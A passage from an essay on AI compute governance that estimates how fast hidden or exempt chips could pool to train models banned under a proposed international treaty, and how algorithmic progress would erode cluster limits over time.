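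The two-year figure applies only to new models. The draft's limit for further training of an existing model is 10^23 FLOP, which sixteen H100s could reach in 73 days under the same assumptions. If they ran in FP16 at 20 percent utilization, which is more realistic for reinforcement learning, it would take about a year. Memory limits which models could be trained this way. A 70-billion-parameter model just fits in an exempt cluster, but DeepSeek-V3, which needs about 10,700 GB, does not.

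### A pooled case, step by step

Suppose 5 million H100e stay outside the regime. That would be a poor result for inspectors. According to Epoch AI, the five largest owners had 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which left about 5.8 million H100e for everyone else. A regime that collected those five companies' chips and little more would therefore leave about 5 million outside.

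Suppose also that 1 percent of the remainder takes part, that each H100e has a peak speed of 990 TFLOP/s (FP16), that utilization is 40 percent, and that splitting the run over many sites wastes five sixths of the work:

- 5,000,000 × 1% = 50,000 H100e taking part
- 50,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 ≈ 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s at peak
- 5 × 10^19 × 0.4 ≈ 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s after utilization
- 2 × 10^19 / 6 ≈ 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s of useful training

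At that speed, 10^24 FLOP takes 3.5 days, 10^25 takes 35 days, and 5 × 10^26 takes 4.8 years.

The sixfold loss is Epoch's extrapolation for 10,000 sites. It is slightly too pessimistic here if the participants have full exempt clusters, because 50,000 H100e would fill only 3,125 of them. Training in FP8 would cut the training times by up to half. The amount of compute left matters more. With the 480,000 H100e estimated to be in exempt clusters, and everything else unchanged, the 10^24 FLOP run would take 36 days and the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run about 50 years.

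### How the errors combine

The speed in this example is a product of five numbers, and four of them are rough estimates or assumptions. When factors multiply, their logarithms add. Independent errors in a sum partly cancel, and their combined size is the square root of the sum of their squares. If each of n factors is uncertain by a factor f in either direction, the uncertainty of the product is therefore:

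**f^√n**

For five factors, each uncertain by a factor of 3, this gives a combined uncertainty of 3^2.24, or a factor of about 12. The 35 days for 10^25 FLOP could then be anything from 3 days to 13 months. If all five errors went in the same direction, the combined error would be a factor of 243, but that is very unlikely for independent estimates.

Some factors are much more uncertain than others. The peak speed of an H100 is known, but the participation share could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Because the errors are squared before they are added, the largest one accounts for most of the uncertainty in the result, and better data on a minor factor would barely reduce it.

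### Ranges for each kind of hardware

The next table replaces the assumed inputs with estimates for each kind of hardware. Working speed is peak speed times utilization. For accelerators, 400 TFLOP/s is about 40 percent of an H100's FP16 peak, and 250 is about 25 percent. Scher and colleagues assume 1,000, which is about 50 percent of the FP8 peak. The graphics card figures are assumptions, because no public training run shows what utilization thousands of home computers would reach.

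| Hardware | Stock (H100e) | Participation share | Pooling efficiency | Working speed per H100e (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt clusters | 480,000 (100,000–800,000) | 1% (0.1–10%) | 0.3 (0.1–0.6) | 400 (250–1,000) |
| Older accelerators, if exempt by type | 1 million (0.5–2 million) | 1% (0.1–10%) | 0.4 (0.1–0.95) | 400 (250–500) |
| Desktop graphics cards | 10 million (6–13 million) | 0.1% (0.01–5%) | 0.05 (0.01–0.2) | 250 (100–500) |
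| Larger undeclared clusters | 1 million (0.5–2 million) | 10% (1–50%) | 0.4 (0.1–0.95) | 400 (250–1,000) |

The row for older accelerators applies only if negotiators exempt old chip models no matter how many an owner has. Under the MIRI draft, owners could keep old chips only in small sets, which belong in the first row. An exemption by model would leave whole data centers of A100s outside the agreement, so the table uses the same pooling efficiency for them as for the larger undeclared clusters. The participation share is a guess. One percent would be about 32,000 A100s, fewer than Air Street Press counts in large clusters.

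Pooling becomes less efficient as participation rises, so a tenfold error in participation produces only a 6.4-fold error in speed under Epoch's rule, which this calculation uses.

### What memory rules out

The chips must also have enough memory to hold the model. A common rule of thumb for using compute efficiently is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Since training takes 6 operations per parameter per token, the compute is 120 times the square of the number of parameters, which gives an efficient model size for each compute target. The memory figures are minimums because they assume 16 bytes per parameter and leave out intermediate results.

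| Training run (FLOP) | Efficient size (parameters) | Memory | Full exempt clusters per copy | 16 GB graphics cards per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 91 billion | 1.5 TB | 2 | 91 |
| 10^25 | 290 billion | 4.6 TB | 4 | 290 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 2 trillion | 33 TB | 26 | 2,000 |

A group of exempt clusters can avoid splitting the model between them by training a smaller one on more text. An 80-billion-parameter model fits in one cluster. Training it with 10^24 FLOP would take 2.1 trillion tokens, and 10^25 FLOP would take 21 trillion. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion. But 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 1,000 trillion tokens, 70 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 used. A single exempt cluster could not complete a training run of that size, and a group could do so only if each copy of the model spanned at least 26 clusters.

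Graphics cards have to split the model even for a 10^24 FLOP run. For 5 × 10^26 FLOP, even a single layer would be too large for any of them. If a 2-trillion-parameter model had, say, 120 layers, each would have about 17 billion parameters and need about 270 GB of memory, while an RTX 5090 has 32 GB. The cards would have to divide each layer's calculation and exchange results many times in every training step, and home connections are far too slow for that. Mixture-of-experts models might avoid this problem because their layers consist of many smaller parts, and Epoch AI mentions experiments that put those parts on separate machines. But none of the public runs it describes is close to 2 trillion parameters, so it is reasonable to rule out a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run on graphics cards for now.

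### Training times

Each cell in the table gives a short, middle and long training time. "Split" marks runs in which each copy of the model has to span several sites. The short and long times for each kind of hardware combine the separate errors with the square-root rule. The combined rows add the speeds of the different kinds of hardware separately for the fast, middle and slow cases. This assumes that conditions that encourage one kind of owner to take part would encourage the others too.

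| Hardware | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt clusters | 2 / 20 / 300 days | 21 days / 200 days / 8 years | 3 / 28 / 410 years (split) |
| Older accelerators, if exempt by type | 0.8 / 7 / 85 days | 8 days / 72 days / 2.3 years | 1.1 / 10 / 120 years |
| Desktop graphics cards | 3 days / 93 days / 3.7 years (split) | 27 days / 2.5 years / 37 years (split) | Ruled out by memory |
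| These three together | 0.5 / 5 / 63 days | 5 days / 50 days / 1.7 years | 0.8 / 7 / 91 years |
| Larger undeclared clusters | 0.1 / 0.7 / 9 days | 1 / 7 / 85 days | 52 days / 1 year / 12 years |
| All four together | 0.1 / 0.6 / 8 days | 0.9 / 6 / 75 days | 44 days / 10 months / 10 years |

The combined times are optimistic for the violators because they are based on the assumption that data-center chips and home computers can work on one run without slowing each other down, and on a count that includes some old chips twice. The times marked "split" are optimistic too, because the pooling efficiencies come mostly from experiments in which every site held the whole model.

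For exempt clusters, the middle estimate of 20 days is about 1/37 of the drafters' two years, because the drafters' figure is for one owner acting alone, while the 20 days would take about 300 full clusters, all breaking the rule against networking. Covenant-72B, the largest public training run over the internet, ran at roughly 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s. At that speed, 10^24 FLOP would take 145 days and 10^25 would take four years. These are the only estimates here based on a real training run, although its participants' clusters were slightly above the draft's limit.

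Exempt clusters seem unable to complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Even the short estimate is three years, and thousands of owners would have to keep a prohibited project running without interruption for that long. The middle estimate of 28 years is several times the life of the hardware.

In the middle case, 100 undeclared clusters of 1,000 H100e each could together train a model on the scale of Grok 4 in a year. Without such clusters, the remaining chips could be enough to exceed the draft's own 10^24 limit, but probably not the higher limits in Aguirre's essay and *A Narrow Path*. These results depend on a participation share that has no precedent, so the times for undeclared clusters are less reliable than their narrower range suggests.

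The estimates for graphics cards have the widest range. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found nothing that ruled out training on many linked gaming cards in principle, but called massively decentralized training technically infeasible at the time. It added that the loss of performance might not deter a motivated actor. Pluralis Research has since trained a model on a network of volunteers' computers, but its 7.5 billion parameters are less than a tenth of the efficient size for a training run of 10^24 FLOP.

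### Which factors dominate

Training time depends most on the choice of target model. Moving from 10^24 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP lengthens training 500-fold, while for a given target, the long estimate for exempt clusters is about 140 times the short one. Two experts could therefore agree on every hardware estimate and still disagree about whether the remaining computing power is dangerous, because they have different models in mind.

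Participation accounts for most of the uncertainty from the hardware factors. The table below shows how far the training time on exempt clusters could still differ from the middle estimate if researchers knew one of the factors exactly.

| Factor known exactly | Training could be faster by | Training could be slower by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 times | 15 times |
| Participation share | 3.5 times | 7 times |
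| Stock of chips | 9 times | 9 times |
| Pooling efficiency | 8 times | 12 times |
| Working speed | 8 times | 14 times |

A better count of exempt clusters would mainly help rule out the slow cases, because the true stock could be nearly five times smaller than the middle estimate but not twice as large. It would make almost no difference to a negotiator worried about the fast cases.

More precise sales data would help even less. Epoch AI's quarterly A100 sales estimates are uncertain by only about 1.3-fold in either direction, compared with tenfold uncertainty about how many owners would join a prohibited run. Research on why people join distributed projects and how many leave when the work becomes illegal would be more useful than another year of chip counts.

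### Halving the cluster limit

The MIRI drafters suggest they might lower the limit from 16 to 8 H100e, which would double every training time for an owner acting alone. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take four years instead of two, and one of 10^23 FLOP would take 146 days instead of 73.

The effect on pooled training depends on what happens to the chips above the new limit:

- If every owner has a full cluster and hands over half of it, the exempt stock halves, and the middle time for 10^24 FLOP rises from 20 to 40 days.
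- If computing power is spread evenly over cluster sizes on a logarithmic scale, with as much in clusters of 1 to 2 H100e as in those of 8 to 16, the clusters between 8 and 16 hold a quarter of the exempt total. Collecting them lengthens the run by about a third, to 27 days.
- If the chips stay outside in twice as many places, the total doesn't change. By Epoch's rule, doubling the number of sites wastes about 14 percent more compute, so the run takes 23 days.

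Article V forbids governments from breaking up clusters to bring them under the limit, so the last outcome would violate it. But a lower limit does little against pooled training unless authorities collect the chips.

Halving the exempt stock achieves even less if there are large undeclared clusters. In the middle case, with all four kinds of hardware, it would add 15 minutes to a run of 10^24 FLOP that takes about 15 hours. Finding half of the undeclared clusters instead would lengthen that run to about 24 hours, and the run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP from 10 months to 17. Inspectors would probably do more good looking for sites with 1,000 chips than checking whether laboratories have eight chips or sixteen.

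The pooled totals understate the risk of raising the limit. With a limit of 100 H100e, one owner could reach 10^24 FLOP in 117 days, without partners or losses from a slow connection. With a limit of 1,000, it would take less than 12 days. These single-owner times are the main argument for a low limit.

### Collecting old accelerators and fast gaming cards

Exempting older accelerators by type would greatly increase the computing power that could lawfully stay outside the agreement. In the middle case, exempt clusters and graphics cards together would take about 16 days to perform 10^24 FLOP. Adding the older accelerators would cut this to 5 days. For 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the time would fall from 28 years to about 7.

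A single owner could do much of this training alone. Twenty thousand A100s in one building equal about 6,300 H100e. At 40 percent utilization, they would complete 10^24 FLOP in under five days and 10^25 FLOP in about a month and a half, with no pooling losses. An exemption for old chips therefore makes sense only if it is limited to small quantities, as in the MIRI draft.

Whether to collect graphics cards is harder to decide. Cards with at least 24 GB of memory hold an estimated 7 to 17 percent of the computing power of all desktop cards. If every kind of card could contribute equally, collecting these cards would lengthen a training run of 10^24 FLOP on desktop cards from 93 days to between 100 and 112. That is a small delay for taking 4 to 10 million cards from their owners.

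Training would take longer if cards with less memory couldn't take part. A 91-billion-parameter model with 80 layers has about 1.1 billion parameters per layer, and each layer needs 18 GB, which fits on a 24 GB card but not a 16 GB one. If each card must hold a full layer, only the high-memory cards are useful, and at the same participation share they would need about 13 months. Collecting those cards would then end this kind of training. But the memory requirement is probably not firm, since a group could train a smaller model or one with thinner layers.

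Either way, desktop cards add little to the combined speed of cards and exempt clusters in the middle cases. Exempt clusters alone would take 20 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, compared with 16 days with the cards. Cards matter more if rewards draw in several percent of their owners. In the fast case, they supply about 44 percent of the combined speed. Preventing large payments for participation might therefore accomplish more than collecting the cards, with far less burden on gamers.

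### A check against Folding@home

Epoch AI estimates that a network with Folding@home's peak speed could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. At that speed, 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, the three targets would take 4.8 days, 48 days and 6.5 years. These times are close to those in the worked pooled case and about one-twentieth of the middle estimates for desktop graphics cards.

The difference comes entirely from the assumed pooling efficiency of 0.05. Folding@home's simulations ran separately, so they didn't have pooling losses. Before those losses, the 200,000 cards in the middle estimate have a combined working speed of 2.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s, almost exactly Folding@home's peak. Folding@home had somewhat more cards, but today's cards are faster.

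At that pooling efficiency, a network the size of Folding@home would do about 10^24 FLOP of useful training in 100 days. That would barely reach the MIRI draft's ban threshold, rather than exceed it twentyfold.

Epoch's comparison with Bitcoin suggests a much larger training run, about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, which is more than any of the proposed bans allows. But the comparison assumes people could buy new equipment, which a consolidation regime would block, so Folding@home is the better guide to what they could do with the cards they already own.

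## How fast would the answer change after the regime begins?

The hardware outside a consolidation regime would change slowly, but the compute needed to train a given model could fall fast. In five years, the computing power of gaming cards would perhaps double, and that of the accelerators would shrink. If training methods kept improving threefold a year, the compute needed would fall 243-fold in that time.

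The hardware is a stock with inflows and losses:

**remainder next year = remainder this year + new chips that stay outside − chips that fail or go to scrap**

### Graphics cards keep arriving

Makers ship about 45 million desktop graphics cards a year. If the average new card is as fast as an RTX 5070, which is a generous assumption, they add 2.8 million H100e annually. About 38 million cards from five years earlier leave the stock each year, which removes about 1 million H100e if they are as fast as an RTX 3060. The present stock of roughly 10 million H100e would therefore grow by nearly 2 million in the first year.

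After that, growth depends on how much faster new cards get. The RTX 5060 is about 50 percent faster than the RTX 3060, which came out four years earlier. The RTX 5090 is 27 percent faster than the RTX 4090, which came out a little over two years earlier. Both gains work out to about 11 percent a year. If sales stayed constant and new cards got 10 percent faster each year, the stock would reach about 18 million H100e after five years. In the middle case, this would shorten a run of 10^24 FLOP on desktop cards from 93 days to about 52.

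Gaming cards could improve faster than that. Epoch AI estimates that AI hardware's speed per dollar grows 1.35-fold a year, and at that rate the stock would reach 33 million H100e. Memory has improved less evenly than speed. Most RTX 3060s have 12 GB and the RTX 5060 has 8 GB, while the top card went from 24 GB to 32 GB. The number of cards able to hold part of a large model may therefore grow more slowly than the stock's total speed.

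### Accelerators stop arriving and start to fail

If chip tracking works, no new accelerators will be added to the stock outside the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to work, because in the worst case governments could halt production at the few factories that make the chips. Inspectors would then only have to find chips that existed when the agreement began.

If every hardware failure destroyed a chip, half of those chips would be gone after four years of continuous use. This estimate is based on Meta's training of Llama 3.1, which had one hardware failure per about 50,000 GPU-hours. A chip running all year works 8,760 hours, so that rate is 0.175 failures per chip per year.

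But many of these failures can be repaired, and a failure that interrupts a training run doesn't necessarily destroy the chip. If one failure in five were permanent (an illustrative share), 84 percent of the chips would still work after five years. Chips that sit idle much of the time would probably last longer.

Failures would be a nuisance for someone training alone on sixteen H100s. A two-year run takes 280,000 chip-hours, so the owner could expect five or six failures. If all of them were permanent and no replacements were available, the run would take about two and a half years instead of two, as long as the model still fit in the memory of the surviving chips.

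Owners would also have less reason to retire old chips, since they might be unable to buy newer ones. According to Epoch AI, chips shipped in the last two years make up most of the stock, so the remainder would be mostly new when the regime starts. If accelerators last three to six years, most losses would come between one and six years after the start.

### What a year of delay adds

The world's stock of accelerators has grown about 3.3-fold a year, although Epoch AI's latest figure is closer to 2.6-fold. A search that misses a fixed percentage of the stock therefore leaves more chips outside each year governments wait. Accelerators outside a regime would have made up 5 to 7 percent of the stock at the end of 2025. The table applies 5 percent to the estimated stock in late September 2026, about 42 million H100e.

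| Start of the regime | Missed if the stock grows 2.6-fold a year | Missed if it grows 3.3-fold a year | Share of the stock that existed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | 2.1 million H100e | 2.1 million H100e | 100% |
| One year later | 5.5 million | 6.9 million | 30–38% |
| Two years later | 14 million | 23 million | 9–15% |

The last column shows that chips with poor sales records become a small part of the total. A government that began registering sales now could therefore have records for 85 to 91 percent of the stock in two years, even without a treaty. But the older chips would still exist, and a million H100e with no known owner would remain about a million even as their share fell.

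Assuming a constant miss rate may also be too pessimistic. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity at a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year. If most new chips go to giant sites, inspectors will find them easily and the percentage they miss will fall. Exempt clusters should also grow less than the world stock, because the limit caps each one. Delay mainly increases the number of large clusters that could go undeclared.

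Scher and colleagues add that waiting makes chip production more likely to spread beyond today's few suppliers. That would weaken the assumption that no new accelerators arrive.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

Algorithmic progress means that reaching a given capability takes less compute over time. Estimates of the reduction range from about 2-fold to 60-fold a year, partly because researchers measure different things.

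The usual figure of threefold comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which researchers led by Anson Ho compared hundreds of models released since 2012. They fitted a formula that separates the effects of compute and release date on how well a model predicts text. By extrapolating, they found that better methods between 2014 and 2023 had the same effect as using about 22,000 times more compute. This covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from text.

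Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability, then took two steps to separate methods from compute:

- Models in one Llama family share the same training recipe, so differences between them show what extra compute achieves. Averaged over three families, capability rose by 0.168 units each time compute grew by a factor of e, or about 2.7.
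- Leading models improved by 0.297 units a year more than their compute explained. Compute would have had to grow by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, to produce the same gain.

The range around that 6 is wide, from 1 to 50, because the rates differ between Llama families. The rate is 5 for Llama, 4 for Llama 2 and 20 for Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues don't know why, and they trust the Llama 3.1 result less.

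*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI Technical Governance Team, 2025) measures how quickly the training compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. For each score on a combined benchmark index, it fits a line through successive models that reached the score with less training compute than any before them. In the median line, the compute required falls 16-fold a year. A weighted average gives 57-fold, which the title rounds to 60.

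The average depends heavily on one score level, where the line falls 30,000-fold a year. Without that level, the same weights give about 25-fold. In the comments under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who worked on the 2025 benchmark paper, argued that such erratic slopes show that the method is unreliable. He also thought it overestimates progress, because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks, and because reasoning models need less training compute partly because they use more compute when they answer.

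Shah nevertheless agreed that threefold is too low an estimate for catching up. He predicted the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model's score would fall about thirteenfold in a year. The MIRI author expected 20-fold, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 200, so the two disagreed more about the method than about the estimate.

The speed of catching up is the relevant measure if a group outside the regime wants to copy an existing model, but it probably overstates how fast progress would be during a long agreement. Part of that speed comes from distilling stronger models, and a halt would stop the supply of new ones. A group seeking an ability that no model has yet reached would have to rely on the slower kind of progress.

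In a 2026 Epoch AI essay, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho reviews this literature and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. He acknowledges weaknesses in the evidence. His 2024 paper assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, and a critic has argued that correcting this could lower its estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. Tenfold a year would also imply a millionfold gain in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which he finds hard to explain from their designs.

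A simpler comparison in the essay supports a lower rate of gain, two- to fivefold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores much better on the MMLU knowledge test.

### Do small training runs gain less?

They do, but "small" here means far smaller than anything that matters for the regime. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They removed improvements from a small language model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Adding published estimates for other improvements brought the total to less than 100-fold.

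Most of the missing gain seems to come from changes that help more as training runs grow. The largest was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text step by step, to transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer needed about an eighth of an LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and a 29th to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extend these results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, add the other improvements, and get a total gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year.

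Ho points out that their LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the extension requires the curves to stay straight over five more orders of magnitude.

Even if the result is right, it offers little protection against a group outside the regime. The total of less than 100-fold applies at around 10^15 FLOP, a tenth of what one RTX 5090 performs in two minutes at 40 percent utilization. A run of 10^24 FLOP is almost 80 times larger than the largest scale in Gundlach's extrapolation, so it would benefit fully from existing methods. The group would miss out only on future methods that help solely in still larger runs.

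### How soon a shortfall closes

Suppose a group can perform only a hundredth of the compute that a dangerous model needs today. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of r each year, the group could train that model after ln(100)/ln(r) years without new hardware. The last column repeats the calculation for a 500-fold gap, the ratio of Grok 4's estimated training compute to the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

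| Estimate | Gain per year | 100-fold gap closes in | 500-fold gap closes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 6.2 years | 8.4 years |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | 4.2 years | 5.7 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 2.6 years | 3.5 years |
| Epoch AI essay | 10 | 2.0 years | 2.7 years |
| MIRI Technical Governance Team | 16–60 | 1.7–1.1 years | 2.2–1.5 years |

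A cluster limit would weaken at the same pace. After two years of threefold annual improvement, sixteen H100s could do what 144 could do at the start. The MIRI draft lets its governing bodies lower the limits on training runs, but this helps less with chips that nobody monitors. To keep the same protection, inspectors would have to collect ever smaller clusters.

### Would a ban on AI research slow this down?

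The MIRI draft restricts both training and research into better training methods, and relies on interviews and whistleblowers to detect violations. Nobody has measured what such a ban would achieve, because no country has tried one. The available evidence is about limits on researchers' computers.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, by Peter Barnett of MIRI, catalogs 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the computing power each original paper used. About half would have been possible on eight H100s, half the largest cluster the MIRI draft exempts. *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, trained all its models on one machine with eight P100s, together equal to about a sixth of an H100e in FP16. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no compute because they only perform the same calculation more efficiently.

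Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically. His count leaves out failed experiments and later tests at full scale, so the true requirements may be higher. The hardware used for a typical innovation also grew about 2.1-fold a year, and would reach around 1,000 H100s in 2028 if that trend continued.

Gundlach and colleagues are more optimistic about limits. If the most valuable methods are clearly useful only in large runs, researchers without large computers may fail to recognize them. The two findings are compatible, because Barnett counts innovations without weighing their importance. But the transformer is a reason not to rely on researchers missing such methods, since it produced the largest gain in Gundlach's analysis and researchers found it with very little hardware.

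DeepSeek is an example of progress under hardware restrictions. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that US export controls limited the company's access to the best chips, yet the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million for Llama 3.1 405B. But the most helpful innovations work best at scale, and DeepSeek still had far more chips than any exempt cluster would have.

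A ban would also have to cover work on training data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a 2026 essay, uses small training runs to compare improvements in models between 2019 and 2025 with improvements in public text collections. The data accounted for more of the gain, although the essay cautions against a simple reading of that result. Collecting and filtering text looks much like ordinary software work, so a ban on it would be harder to define. Good collections that are already public would remain available even with a ban.

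A legal ban could still slow progress much more than a limit on computers, because it would end most funding, hiring and publication. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it reduced progress from threefold to 1.2-fold a year. A hundredfold gap would then take 25 years to close instead of about four. But to do that, the ban would have to cut the logarithmic rate of progress to a sixth. If it only halved that rate, to 1.7-fold a year, the gap would close in a little over eight years.

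### How long a training run is worth making

Slower progress has a side effect, which is that very long training runs become worthwhile. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, consider a developer who wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting later gives access to better chips and methods but leaves less time to train. If everything together improves at a continuous rate g, the useful compute is proportional to e^(g × waiting time) × training time. Waiting slightly longer stops helping when the training time left equals 1/g:

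**longest useful run = 1 / (g for hardware + g for software + g for spending)**

Each g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. For example, if software improves threefold a year, its g is ln(3), or 1.10.

| Case | Hardware | Software | Spending | Longest useful run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 values | 1.32 | 1.72 | 2.8 | 6.5 months |
| Recent growth | 1.35 | 3 | 2.4 | 5.3 months |
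| Recent growth, constant spending | 1.35 | 3 | 1 | 8.6 months |
| Fixed chips, research continues (illustrative) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 11 months |
| Fixed chips, research slowed (illustrative) | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 5.5 years |

The recent values, including the 2.4-fold annual growth in training spending, are Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch prefers the 8.6-month result because a developer can add newly bought chips during a run and so doesn't need to wait for a bigger budget.

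Developers may not plan this way. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* reports that the lengths of past training runs fit all but the shortest of the 2022 limits, but do not support the theory of how developers choose those lengths.

The formula works better as advice for a group outside the regime than as a prediction, and it also applies without a deadline. A group that wants to match a certain model would finish soonest by waiting to start until the run would take 1/g. In the middle estimate, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on exempt clusters would take 28 years if it began at once. With methods improving threefold a year, the group could wait about three years, until 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP was enough, and then train for 11 months, finishing after four years in total.

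If a research ban held progress to 1.2-fold a year, the best plan would be to wait nine years and then train for five and a half. That total of more than 14 years is well beyond the three to six years that accelerators probably last, whereas a total of four years is within that range.
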